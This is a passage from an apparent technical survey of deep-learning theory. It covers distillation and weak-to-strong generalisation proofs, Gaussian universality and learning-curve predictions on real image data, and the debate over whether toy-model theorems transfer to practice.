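Other theories of distillation start from models in which the student has no features to learn. In Phuong and Lampert (2019), *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, teacher and student are both linear classifiers, and the soft label for input x is σ(⟨w*, x⟩), where w* is the teacher's weight vector and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a probability. The sigmoid is invertible, so each soft label gives the exact value of ⟨w*, x⟩, whereas a hard label gives only its sign. With n examples in d dimensions, the student has n linear equations for d unknowns. If n is at least d, it recovers w* exactly. If n is smaller, gradient descent from zero converges to

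ŵ = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀw*,

the projection of the teacher's weights onto the span of the training inputs. This is the minimum-norm interpolator from benign overfitting, applied to labels without noise. For isotropic Gaussian inputs and n = d/2, the angle between ŵ and w* is about 45 degrees, so teacher and student disagree on a quarter of new inputs. With n = 0.9d, they disagree on about 10%. Phuong and Lampert show that the student learns faster if the inputs tend to point along the teacher's weight vector, and they extend the result to deep linear networks with small, balanced starting weights.

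The theory explains why a student learns faster from soft labels than from hard ones. But it measures success by agreement with the teacher, so it cannot explain why a student sometimes outperforms its teacher.

*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) addresses that case for regression with a penalty on the norm of the fitted function, and proves that each round of self-distillation further limits the number of basis functions in the solution. A simplified version with a fixed ridge penalty c shows why. Along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue λ, the model reproduces a fraction λ/(λ + c) of the label component. Each round of training on the previous model's predictions multiplies by this fraction again. After one round of self-distillation, a strong direction that kept 90% of its label component keeps 81%, and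 a weak direction that kept 10% keeps 1%. If the weak directions contain mostly noise, the student improves on its teacher. After ten rounds, the strong direction has also lost more than two thirds of its label component, and the model underfits.

This matches Pham and colleagues' finding that most of the gain comes from the first round. But if the penalty is zero, the model reproduces all its labels and self-distillation changes nothing. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks fit all their training labels, so the explanation applies to them only if training regularises them in some other way.

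Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, argue that distillation speeds up training without improving the final model. Their first setting is a generalised linear model, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, trained by SGD. The teacher sees all the input coordinates and the student only some. The student reaches the same solution whether it trains on the teacher's predictions or on the original labels. For linear regression, this is because projecting the labels onto the functions the teacher can represent, and then onto those the student can represent, gives the same result as projecting them directly onto the student's functions.

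Training with a teacher reaches this solution with less noise, because the soft label is the average label for the input and so has no label noise. Suppose the label noise has variance 1 and the coordinates hidden from the student add a variance of 0.1. The gradient noise is then proportional to 1.1 with ordinary labels and 0.1 with soft labels, so distillation needs about one-eleventh as many steps to reach the same accuracy. Xie and colleagues prove a similar result for approximating a matrix by one of rank 1, under a condition on the matrix's size and spectrum. They also cite experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which students with enough data and a well-chosen teacher did no better than the same models trained directly.

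The disagreement with Allen-Zhu and Li depends on the size of the network relative to the data. Xie and colleagues' finite-data theorem assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, which every training run eventually reaches. In an interpolating network, many solutions fit the data, and the labels and random initialisation determine which one training finds. The multi-view theorem depends on training being able to reach different solutions. When there is too much data for the student to fit, both accounts may imply that the teacher only speeds up training.

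### Students that outperform weak teachers

Since 2023, much of the theory has concerned the reverse case, weak-to-strong generalisation, in which the teacher is less capable than the student. Burns and colleagues introduced the term after fine-tuning GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-sized model and finding that the student outperformed its teacher. They meant this as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) points out that work on this case usually concerns fine-tuning, because "weak" and "strong" refer to the quality of the pretrained representations.

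*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives an example that can be worked by hand. The weak model's first coordinate is √η·y + √(1 − η)·ζ, where y is the label, ζ is random noise and η lies between 0 and 1. The strong model's first coordinate is y itself. Both models also have many coordinates of pure noise.

1. The teacher learns to multiply its first coordinate by about √η, so it predicts ηy + √(η(1 − η))·ζ. For η = 0.6, this is 0.6y plus noise, with a mean squared error of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40.
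2. The student trains on these predictions and fits them almost exactly. Its first coordinate matches only the 0.6y, so it has to fit the rest with its noise coordinates.
3. On new inputs, the noise coordinates are unrelated to those in training and add almost nothing. The student predicts 0.6y, with an error of 0.16.

This is benign overfitting, with the teacher's errors in place of label noise. The student discards the teacher's random errors but keeps its systematic error, the factor of 0.6.

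Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove a more extreme result for classification. Teacher and student are minimum-norm interpolators on Gaussian inputs. A few input directions, including the one that determines the label, have more variance than the rest. The student's features contain the teacher's, so the student could reproduce all the teacher's mistakes. Suppose there are 100 correctly labelled examples and ten high-variance directions. These directions have about 316 times the variance of the others in the student's million features, and about 16 times in the teacher's 100,000 features. Ignoring constants, the theorems give the teacher an error of about 42%, close to chance. The student predicts well if the teacher labels more than about 630 further examples, and performs at chance if it labels fewer.

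Wu and Sahai also show that a model cannot raise itself from guessing to accurate prediction in this way. If teacher and student have the same features, the student succeeds only where the teacher already does. Self-distillation can help in the multi-view theorem because two networks with the same architecture can learn different features from different random initialisations. Minimum-norm interpolation rules this out.

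Regression results cover the cases between success and failure. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives exact conditions under which a ridge-regression student beats its teacher, in terms of the penalties, the noise and the ratios of dimension to sample size. In *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), if the true signal is low-dimensional for both models, the student inherits the teacher's error only in the few directions that carry the signal. Under that condition, self-distillation only removes noise. According to Oh and colleagues, whose own work is described below, *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (2024) proves that a student can do better with a weak teacher than with a strong one, but that this does not change how fast the error falls with more data.

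Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, use the signal-noise model to prove a weak-to-strong result for a network that learns features. Each input has two signal patches and one noise patch. Signals are either easy or hard, and a linear teacher cannot learn the hard ones because they can appear with either sign. A share p_e of inputs has only easy signals, p_h has only hard signals, and p_b has one of each. The teacher is right on nearly all inputs that contain an easy signal and is at chance on the rest, so its error is about p_h/2.

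The student, a two-layer ReLU network, trains on the teacher's labels. It learns the hard signal from inputs with both signals, which the teacher labels correctly, and can then classify inputs on which the teacher does no better than chance. Overfitting to the teacher's mistakes is benign when n·p_b²‖ν‖⁴ exceeds σ⁴d by a large enough constant factor, where ν is the hard signal vector and σ² is the noise variance. When n·p_b²‖ν‖⁴ is smaller than σ⁴d by another constant factor, the test error is at least 0.12p_h. This is Kou and colleagues' threshold for the hard signal, with n replaced by n·p_b² because the student learns that signal only from inputs with both signals.

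In a simulation with d = 2,000, the two sides of the condition are equal at about 150 examples. With 75 examples, the student fitted all its labels and stayed near its teacher's 85% accuracy, and with 2,000 it clearly exceeded that accuracy. With 20,000, the student became almost perfect early in training and then got worse as it fitted the teacher's mistakes. Oh and colleagues prove the early success but not the later decline.

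Another experiment used MNIST images changed to have bright and very faint digits and a border of noise. The student's advantage was −1.4 points with 500 examples, 2.4 with 1,000 and 0.7 with 2,500. The standard deviations between runs were mostly between 1 and 4 points, so this pattern is only suggestive.

### Which simplifications the settings share

Oh and colleagues' setting lies between Kou and colleagues' model of benign overfitting and the multi-view model.

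| | Kou and colleagues | Oh and colleagues | Allen-Zhu and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | Two | Two | k, growing without limit |
| Signals | One | Easy and hard | Two per class, either sufficient |
| Wrong training labels | Random flips | The teacher's mistakes | None |
| Activation | ReLU | ReLU | Smoothed ReLU |
| Dimension | At least of order n² | At least of order n for the student, n² for the teacher | A large power of k |
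| Source of the test error | Memorised noise outweighs the signal | Memorised noise outweighs the hard signal | One feature per class never learned |

All three proofs use artificial inputs made of patches, with orthogonal signals and Gaussian noise in high dimension. Their networks have two layers with fixed output weights and are trained by full-batch gradient descent from small random weights. Because the signals are orthogonal, the proofs can track the growth of each one separately. If these shared assumptions misrepresent real training, all three results are weakened, so their agreement is not independent support for any of them.

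The benign-overfitting proofs and the multi-view model describe different kinds of failure. In the benign-overfitting proofs, the network learns some of the signal, and it fails on new inputs if the memorised noise outweighs that signal. In the multi-view model, a single network also memorises noise to fit the leftover single-view examples, but it fails because it never learned the feature those examples show. More data of the same kind lowers the error in Kou and colleagues' setting by strengthening the signal relative to the noise, whereas in the multi-view theorem a single network's error stays at about μ/2 throughout the range the theorem covers.

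The multi-view theorem also requires that the student can represent every feature of its teacher. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) shows, in a simplified model, that distillation fails if the teacher relies on a feature the student cannot represent, even though the teacher performs well on its own. The model has orthogonal features and a two-layer student with a cubic activation, and the task is to learn to resist deliberately altered inputs.

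Kou and colleagues make the initial weights small so that their effect soon disappears, and the threshold for benign overfitting does not depend on the seed. The multi-view proof instead relies on random initialisation, because the seed determines which feature of each class a network learns. If all ten networks learned the same features, neither the ensemble nor its student would improve on a single network.

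## When Gaussian data predict results on real data

Most of the proofs so far assume Gaussian inputs or Gaussian noise, but photographs are not Gaussian. For some quantities, a formula derived for Gaussian data also gives the right answer for other data, a property theorists call universality. Universality explains why some very simplified settings closely predict measurements on real images, and the conditions it requires show where such predictions fail.

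### What universality means

A model that is linear in fixed features, such as a random feature model or a kernel method, maps an input x to p features φ(x) and predicts from the weighted sum s = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩/√p. Its Gaussian surrogate is trained on Gaussian vectors instead of the real features. These vectors have the same mean and covariance as the features, and the same covariance with the quantity that determines the label. Universality holds if the model and its surrogate converge to the same training error and the same test error as the problem grows. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses essentially this definition, under the name Gaussian equivalence.

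A universality claim applies to a particular quantity, class of features and limit, and may not hold if any of these changes. In the usual limit, the number of examples n, the number of features p and the input dimension d grow in fixed proportion. Individual features may be far from Gaussian; for example, a ReLU feature is exactly zero for half of all Gaussian inputs.

### Why means and covariances can be enough

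If the label depends on x only through t = ⟨θ*, x⟩, as in a single-index model, the test error depends on x only through s and t. Since s is a sum of p small terms, a central limit theorem applies if the terms are weakly dependent and no single weight dominates. The pair (s, t) is then approximately Gaussian, so its means, variances and covariance determine the test error, as they do for Gaussian inputs.

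*The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) proves a Gaussian equivalence theorem for inputs x = σ(Ac), where c is a Gaussian vector, A is a fixed matrix and σ is a non-linear function applied to each coordinate. For the theorem to hold, the network's weights must avoid the few directions in which the coordinates of x depend strongly on one another. The conditions are stricter for ReLU than for odd functions such as tanh, because ReLU has a quadratic component.

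For random features of Gaussian inputs, the surrogate has an explicit form. If f_i is the weight vector of hidden unit i, the surrogate replaces the feature σ(⟨f_i, x⟩) by

μ₀ + μ₁⟨f_i, x⟩ + μ₂z_i,

where z_i is independent Gaussian noise, μ₀ is the average of σ(z) for a standard normal z, μ₁ is the average of zσ(z), and μ₂ makes the variance match. For ReLU, these constants are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30. The model is therefore equivalent to a linear model with noisy inputs, and the non-linearity contributes only noise.

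Whether the quadratic part of the features acts as pure noise depends on how the number of features p grows with the input dimension d. Two random weight vectors of length about 1 have an inner product of about 1/√d, and the quadratic parts of their features have a correlation of about the square of that, 1/d. These correlations have little effect when p is proportional to d, but their combined effect is large when p is proportional to d², and the quadratic part then no longer acts as pure noise.

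### Swapping one example at a time

The central limit theorem alone does not prove that a Gaussian surrogate predicts the model's results, because it requires weights chosen independently of x, and trained weights depend on the features. Training also gives the model and its surrogate different weights. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, solved both problems with Lindeberg's method, a swapping argument.

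1. Define n + 1 training problems. In problem k, the first k examples have Gaussian features and the rest have their original ones. Problem 0 is the real model and problem n is the surrogate.
2. Problems k − 1 and k differ only in example k. Without this example the two are identical, and their common solution w is independent of example k.
3. Put the example back. The minimum training loss rises by an amount that depends, to a good approximation, only on the example's label and on its output ⟨w, φ⟩/√p under the old weights.
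4. Because w is independent of the example, the central limit theorem applies to this output. The average rise is therefore almost the same for the original and the Gaussian features.

Each swap changes the average loss by at most about p^(−3/2), up to logarithmic factors. There are n swaps, and n is proportional to p, so the total change is at most about p^(−1/2). With 10,000 features, this is about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

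Hu and Lu use the same result to obtain the test error. They add two small terms to the training loss, one proportional to the variance of the output on new inputs and the other to its covariance with t. The derivative of the minimum loss with respect to the size of each term gives the corresponding variance or covariance at the solution. If the minimum losses of the model and the surrogate agree for all small sizes, and the limit is smooth, the variance and covariance also agree, and they determine the test error.

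The theorem assumes a convex loss, a strongly convex penalty on the weights, random first-layer weights, a smooth, odd activation function and a target that depends on one direction of the input. ReLU is not odd, but in Hu and Lu's simulations with 200 input dimensions and 600 examples, the ReLU model's errors were already very close to its surrogate's. The inputs are still Gaussian, so the theorem covers non-Gaussian features but not images.

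Goldt and colleagues moved closer to real images by using generative networks trained on CIFAR-10, which turn Gaussian noise into realistic pictures. A two-layer teacher network labelled each picture from the noise that produced it, and a student with two hidden units learned from the pictures in one pass of SGD. Their equations use only the covariance of the pixels and the covariance between pixels and noise, but the predictions matched the measured test error throughout training. For generators with several layers, the equivalence with Gaussian data is a conjecture that these experiments support.

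### Learning curves from measured covariances

Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, used the Gaussian formula to predict the error of ridge regression on real data for different training set sizes. They calculated the predictions from the covariance of the features and the covariance between features and labels, both measured on all 70,000 images of a data set. One task was to separate odd from even digits in MNIST, and another was to separate items worn above the waist from those worn below it in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small photographs of clothing. The features came from random projections, a fixed wavelet-based transform or the hidden layers of a trained network.

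The predictions agreed closely with the measured training and test errors, including the peak in test error where the number of examples equals the number of features. They became less accurate when the training set included almost the whole data set. The surrogate's target is exactly linear in some set of features, so its test error can reach zero given enough data, whereas the real test error stays above zero.

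The formula is especially suited to ridge regression because the solution and squared error involve only products of pairs of features and products of features with labels, and averages of such products vary little between distributions with the same covariance. For the same Fashion-MNIST features, the formula clearly mispredicted the share of wrong classifications, which depends on the full distribution of the output. It also failed for logistic regression on grey-scale CIFAR-10 images of animals and other objects, where the outputs were not Gaussian as predicted, mainly in the tails. It worked for logistic regression on generated CIFAR-like images labelled by a network. Both the images and the labels differed between the two experiments, so it is unclear which caused the failure.

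### Predicting test error from training data

Loureiro and colleagues' predictions use statistics of the whole data set. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, used only the training data. They tested an older formula, generalised cross-validation (GCV), which predicts the test error of ridge regression as

training error / A², where A is the average of λ/(λ + eᵢ) over the training examples.

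Here λ is the ridge penalty and the eᵢ are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix divided by n. If A is 0.2, the formula predicts a test error 25 times the training error.

Wei and colleagues used neural tangent kernels from standard image networks, most of them pretrained on ImageNet. Regression with these kernels was reasonably accurate, with a classification error of 6.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.3% for fine-tuning the network. Across many training set sizes and penalties, over 90% of the predictions of squared error were within 0.09 of the true value, in both absolute and relative terms.

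The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual test error for GCV, for a formula based only on the eigenvalues, and for a measure based on the norm of the fitted weights. The last two columns give the exponent α from fitting n^(−α) to the error with the best penalty.

| Data and network | GCV | Eigenvalues only | Norm | Actual α | α from GCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, untrained ResNet-18 | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 | 0.166 | 0.192 |
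| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 | 0.162 | 0.182 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-34 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Flowers-102, pretrained ResNet-50 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 | – | – |
| Food-101, pretrained ResNet-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 | 0.099 | 0.085 |

The norm-based measure correlates negatively with the error in every case, which repeats Nagarajan and Kolter's finding in a linear model. The eigenvalue formula does worse than GCV because it leaves out how well the labels align with the kernel's main directions. On CIFAR-100, pretraining made the ResNet-34 kernel's eigenvalues decay more slowly, which on its own would slow learning, but it also improved the alignment enough to raise α from 0.014 to 0.124. With ten times as much data, the squared error falls by 3% for the untrained kernel and by 25% for the pretrained one.

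Wei and colleagues prove that GCV is accurate whenever the data satisfy a version of the Marchenko–Pastur law. This law holds for linear functions of independent variables, including Gaussian vectors, and mathematicians expect it to hold more widely. The law cannot be verified directly for images, so they checked that several of its consequences were consistent with one another.

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, remove the need to compute the kernel's eigenvalues numerically. They treat the images themselves as Gaussian, with variances γ₁, γ₂, … along their principal directions. For Gaussian data, they prove in two limiting cases that the eigenfunctions of a rotation-invariant kernel are products of Hermite polynomials in these directions. Each product's eigenvalue is a constant set by its total degree,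 multiplied by the variance of each direction raised to the polynomial's degree in that direction. With γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 0.1, the degree-2 products have relative eigenvalues of 1 (first direction only), 0.1 (both directions) and 0.01 (second direction only), so kernel regression learns them in that order.

This approximation, together with a polynomial decomposition of the labels, predicted learning curves on CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet. Fully connected networks that learn features also learned polynomials of the CIFAR-5m images in the predicted order. Karkada and colleagues distinguish two assumptions in this method, either of which could fail without the other. The first is that the images are close enough to Gaussian for the eigenfunctions to be right, and the second is the usual universality assumption about the kernel's features, which is used to compute the test error from the eigenvalues.

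### Clusters and labels that follow them

Images form clusters by class, which a single-peaked Gaussian cannot reproduce. *Are Gaussian data all you need?* (2023) examines when one Gaussian can replace a mixture of several. Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues used the replica method to calculate the errors of linear models on mixtures whose labels depend on one direction in the input space. A single Gaussian gives the same errors if that direction is unrelated to the cluster centres, all clusters have the same covariance, and the loss and the labelling rule are symmetric.

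Pesce and colleagues tested Gaussian predictions on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 after passing the images through random features. The predictions agreed well with the measured errors, but the labels were artificial, generated from a random direction. On the raw pixels of grey-scale CIFAR-10 images, the Gaussian formula still predicted the training error of ridge regression, but the test error deviated clearly from the prediction. They attribute this deviation to clusters with different covariances.

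Real labels usually correlate with the clusters, and Pesce and colleagues found that even a small correlation between the target direction and the cluster centres makes the test error differ from the Gaussian prediction. For ridge regression, this is partly due to the choice of Gaussian. Suppose two clusters have variance 1 in every direction and centres at distance 2 from the origin in opposite directions. The mixture then has variance 5 along the line between the centres, but the comparison Gaussian has variance 1 there. If the target lies along this line and the labels have no noise, Pesce and colleagues' formula gives a test error 44% below the Gaussian prediction at their simulation settings of 1.2 examples per dimension and a penalty of 0.7. A Gaussian with variance 5 in that direction gives the correct error.

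Matching the variance may not be enough for classification, because the output in classification has two peaks. Pesce and colleagues also found a gap between Gaussian predictions and real results for logistic regression. One remedy is to use a mixture of Gaussians instead. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) shows that such a mixture can replace the real data in several settings, including random features and images from a generative network.

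### The XOR pattern

The exclusive-or (XOR) pattern is a task for which means and covariances are not enough to predict results. The first two input coordinates are s₁ and s₂ plus a little Gaussian noise, where s₁ and s₂ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is y = s₁s₂. The positive class has clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the negative class has clusters at (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

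Both classes have mean zero, and the label has zero covariance with every input coordinate. A Gaussian surrogate for the inputs and label together therefore makes the label independent of the inputs, and no classifier can beat chance on it. But a ReLU network with two hidden units and a constant solves the real task:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1.

Without noise, this equals s₁s₂ exactly. With noise of standard deviation 0.3 in each coordinate, it is wrong on about 1.4% of inputs.

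A surrogate with a separate Gaussian for each class does better, because the two classes have different covariances: x₁ and x₂ are positively correlated in the positive class and negatively correlated in the negative class. This difference disappears with a third coordinate and y = s₁s₂s₃. The positive class then consists of the four points (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Each coordinate averages to zero over these points, as does the product of any two, and the same is true of the negative class. The two classes therefore have the same mean and covariance, so their Gaussian surrogates are identical. The classes differ only in the average of x₁x₂x₃.

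XOR also shows that a surrogate can accurately predict the behaviour of a model that performs poorly. When n, p and d grow in proportion, a random feature model behaves like a linear model, and the target x₁x₂ has no linear part. By the reasoning behind Hu and Lu's theorem, both the model and its surrogate should perform at chance. Universality holds here because the model cannot use the information that the surrogate lacks.

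### Larger models and trained features

Wen and colleagues studied the case where the model can use this information. They let the numbers of examples and random features grow in proportion to d², which is enough to learn quadratic functions. They compared a target whose quadratic and cubic parts were spread randomly over all polynomials of those degrees with one that depended on a single direction. The Gaussian surrogate gives the same prediction for both. In simulations with 50 dimensions and 1,250 examples, this prediction was accurate for the spread-out target under every combination of training and test losses they tried. For the single-direction target, it was accurate only when both losses were the squared error.

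A quadratic function of the input's component along one direction does not become Gaussian as the number of dimensions grows. If G is a standard normal variable, (G² − 1)/√2 has mean 0 and variance 1, but it is negative 68% of the time, whereas a Gaussian with the same mean and variance is negative half the time. This difference affects classification error but not squared error.

Wen and colleagues therefore propose a conditional surrogate, which keeps the relevant direction unchanged and replaces only the rest of the features with Gaussian ones. They prove that it gives the correct training and test errors for a large class of targets and losses. The surrogate makes the theory more accurate but requires knowing which few directions matter.

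Feature learning causes the same problem in a model with fewer features. After one large gradient step, each hidden weight vector is roughly its random starting value plus a multiple of a common vector that points partly along the target direction. All the features then depend on the same projection of the input, so they are no longer weakly dependent and the central limit argument fails. Pesce and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis in which universality held after a fixed number of gradient steps on the first layer but failed when the number of steps grew with the problem size. Fisher and colleagues cite work showing that a single large enough step lets the model outperform linear functions, and that a conditional surrogate can describe the result.

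*Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the part of each weight update that lies outside the teacher's directions with Gaussian noise that has the same conditional mean and, to leading order, the same covariance. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) applies universality to a student trained on a teacher's labels, which add dependencies that the standard results do not cover.

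Loureiro and colleagues accurately predicted the error of ridge regression on the features of trained networks. They fixed the features after training, and the regression's squared error depends only on covariances. The Gaussian formula takes those covariances as given, so it can't predict which features a network will learn. It would also miss effects that depend on other aspects of the data, which may be why Allen-Zhu and Li found that ensembles hardly helped on Gaussian-like inputs but clearly helped on images.

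## The objection that the results do not transfer to practice

Universality covers only a few quantities, chiefly the squared error of models that are linear in fixed features. No comparable result connects photographs to the theorems on benign overfitting or distillation in networks that learn features. Sceptics conclude that those theorems tell us little about the networks people use. Their objection can be written as an argument:

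1. Each theorem is conditional. It describes what happens if the data, the network, the training rule and the sizes meet certain conditions.
2. Real training violates those conditions.
3. When the conditions change, the conclusions change.
4. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that its mechanism operates in practice.

### Testing the premises

Every theorem holds only under its assumptions, including the ones engineers rely on. A theorem applies to practice only if real training resembles its setting in the respects that matter. *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?*, a blog post from about 2022, makes a related point about generalisation bounds. A correct proof settles whether a bound is true, and no experiment can refute it, so a bound is not a scientific theory of why networks generalise. The same is true of a theorem about signal vectors and Gaussian noise. The objection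 is really about whether real training resembles the theorem's setting, which experiments can test.

Real training violates the conditions, often by a wide margin. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions where some proofs need billions, and engineers do not freeze the output weights. But a violation is often a matter of degree. The textbook formula for a pendulum's period assumes an infinitely small swing, which no pendulum has. The formula's error is 0.8% for a swing of 20 degrees to each side and 18% for one of 90 degrees. Physicists can use it safely because they know the size of the error. Some theorems in this field come with a similar estimate, such as Hu and Lu's error of about p^(−1/2) for a model with p features. Theorists have no such estimate for the signal-noise model's results on photographs.

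The conditions are also usually sufficient but not necessary, so the conclusion may still hold when they are violated. Kou and colleagues saw harmless interpolation in a simulation with a quarter of the dimensions their theorem requires. Karhadkar and colleagues wrote that near-orthogonality "highly restricts the applicability" of earlier results to practice, and that the ratio of dimension to examples in a theorem should match the ratios in real use. They then proved benign overfitting without near-orthogonality. This reply shows that the conclusion may hold for real networks, but it does not fully answer the sceptic, who claims only that nobody has given a reason to believe it does.

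Conclusions sometimes change with the conditions. Xu and Chen changed a conclusion from harmful to benign by giving each class its own noise, and replacing the ReLU by its square can change one from benign to harmful. But the objection holds only if the theorist's setting and real training differ in a condition that changes the conclusion. Reversals help to check this because they identify conditions worth measuring. Xu and Chen's result, for example, is a reason to measure how much noise the classes in a real data set share. If a conclusion reversed with every small change of setting, though, sceptics would be right to ignore it.

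### Models chosen for their results

The way theorists choose data models is a more serious problem than unrealistic conditions. Experimenters had seen networks interpolate noisy labels with little harm to test accuracy before anyone proved that a network could do so. A theorist who looks for a data model in which this happens will eventually find one. Its match with experiment is then weak evidence for the model, since many other models would match as well.

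Suppose a network trains on 50 examples, one of them mislabelled, in 10,000 dimensions. It fits every label, yet misclassifies only about 1% of new inputs. Two theorists explain this differently.

- The first assumes a signal of length 6 plus Gaussian noise that is the same for both classes, as in the worked example for two-layer networks. Memorised noise is useless for new inputs.
- The second assumes that 90% of inputs are like this and that the rest belong to five rare types, each making up 2% of inputs and each with its own feature. The training set has one example of each rare type. By memorising it, the network learns to recognise later inputs of that type.

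Both models predict benign overfitting, and the second theorist can adjust the signal strength until the error rates match. The models give different predictions for the effect of removing five correctly labelled examples before training. The figures below come from the class-mean classifier's error formula and assume the network guesses on any rare type it has not seen.

| Change to the training set | Error, same noise for all | Error, with rare types |
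|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Remove five examples at random | 1.6% | about 2% |
| Remove the five most unusual examples | 1.6% | about 6% |

In the first model, hardly any example is unusual, because Gaussian noise vectors in 10,000 dimensions differ in length by less than 1%, so removing any five examples only makes the training set smaller. In the second model, removing the five rare examples leaves the network guessing on a tenth of new inputs, which adds five percentage points to its test error. Removing the unusual examples therefore separates the two models clearly, whereas the original observation cannot distinguish between them and removing examples at random barely does. Xu and Chen ran a test of this kind on real images, and the result fits the second type of model better.

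Choosing a model to fit a known phenomenon is legitimate if the theorist then derives a new prediction from it and tests that prediction. Allen-Zhu and Li did this when they tested whether combining students distilled from the same ensemble helps less than combining ordinary networks.

### The defence from physics and its critics

Simon and colleagues defend solvable settings by comparing them to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which give physicists intuition about much broader classes of system. They argue that deep linear networks, kernel regression and multi-index models play the same role by revealing phenomena and mechanisms to look for in realistic networks. They add that any complete theory of deep learning would have to include the solvable cases.

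The comparison with the harmonic oscillator supports simplified networks better than it supports simplified data. The potential energy of almost any smooth system is close to quadratic near its minimum, so the oscillator approximates nearly every system that moves only a little, and physicists can calculate the corrections. Infinite-width limits have a similar relationship to real networks. The underlying belief, which Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, is that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones. They say that a general benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide would refute it. Many other tractable settings don't approximate practice in this way. For example, no limit turns a photograph into a fixed vector plus Gaussian noise.

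Simon and colleagues concede much of this. They write that classical deep-learning theory relied on highly simplified data models, which left a gap between its predictions and observed behaviour. They add that the solvable models that are non-linear in both weights and inputs each describe only part of training, and that no framework unites them. They hope that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, will give theorists better-defined phenomena to explain.

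*Quick paper review*, an April 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, accepts that this programme will produce some theory but doubts that it will be broad or useful. In the reviewer's view, the research so far has mainly led to more research that explains known phenomena after the fact. Deep-learning engineers had told the reviewer that such theories had not helped with large language models. The post makes one notable exception, for rules that adjust training settings to the size of a model, but argues that one could also find these by experiment or from simple toy models. Days later the reviewer called this judgement too harsh on the work on infinite width, which had made predictions that held in practice.

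Simon and colleagues anticipate the complaint that theory is far from explaining language models. They answer that theories of small parts of deep learning are already useful, citing scaling laws, rules for training settings, methods for tracing a model's outputs to its training data, and some optimisers. Scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, are a weak example because researchers found them by measurement. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can yet predict the exponents of these laws across realistic settings.

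An earlier critic, Hoogland, began the sequence of posts *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* by arguing that classical learning theory has the wrong assumptions, limits, metrics and objectives. Hoogland proposes building on singular learning theory, a Bayesian approach that uses the fact that many settings of a network's weights can compute the same function. The criticism of limits applies well to the lazy regime, but the remedy there was a different infinite-width limit.

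*Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* takes a middle position. It says it is unclear how far the intuition from linear benign overfitting applies to networks that learn their features, but it considers the general lesson obviously true: the training set must be large enough to capture the main structure of the data, and noise must not influence the weights too much.

### How to test transfer

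One approach is to relax the assumptions one at a time and see which ones the conclusion depends on. A theorist can do this by proof, as Karhadkar and colleagues did for the input dimension, and an experimenter by simulation. But each new proof may relax one assumption and tighten another, so that no theorem holds with all of them relaxed. Karhadkar and colleagues' proof, for example, needs fewer dimensions but also a stronger signal and a leaky activation function. Assumptions can also interact, and checking every combination takes 16 experiments for four assumptions and 1,024 for ten.

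Another approach is to measure in a real network the quantity that the proof tracks. Vyas and colleagues did this for the lazy regime and found that the kernel soon changes instead of staying constant. This is harder for proofs that track signal and noise coefficients, because nobody can say exactly which part of a photograph is noise.

A theory can also predict a number, which experimenters then measure in networks the theory does not cover. Simon and colleagues describe a good example, the edge of stability. Suppose the loss is a quadratic function with curvature h. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so training is stable if h is below 2/η and diverges above it. With η = 0.02 the threshold is 100. The distance shrinks at h = 99, where the factor is −0.98, and grows at h = 101, where it is −1.02.

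Experimenters trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent at various learning rates η. In each case, the largest curvature of the loss rose until it reached about 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value. The quadratic model gives this threshold without any fitting to the networks, but it also predicts that training diverges above the threshold, which did not happen. According to Simon and colleagues, later work explains that training does not diverge because the loss of a real network is not quadratic, and the oscillations push the weights towards regions of lower curvature.

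Finally, experimenters can change only the feature of the data on which the proof depends. The change has to be one for which rival models predict different results, like removing the unusual examples in the thought experiment. The codistillation experiments on multi-view structure were of this type.

### Hyperparameters that carry over from small models to large ones

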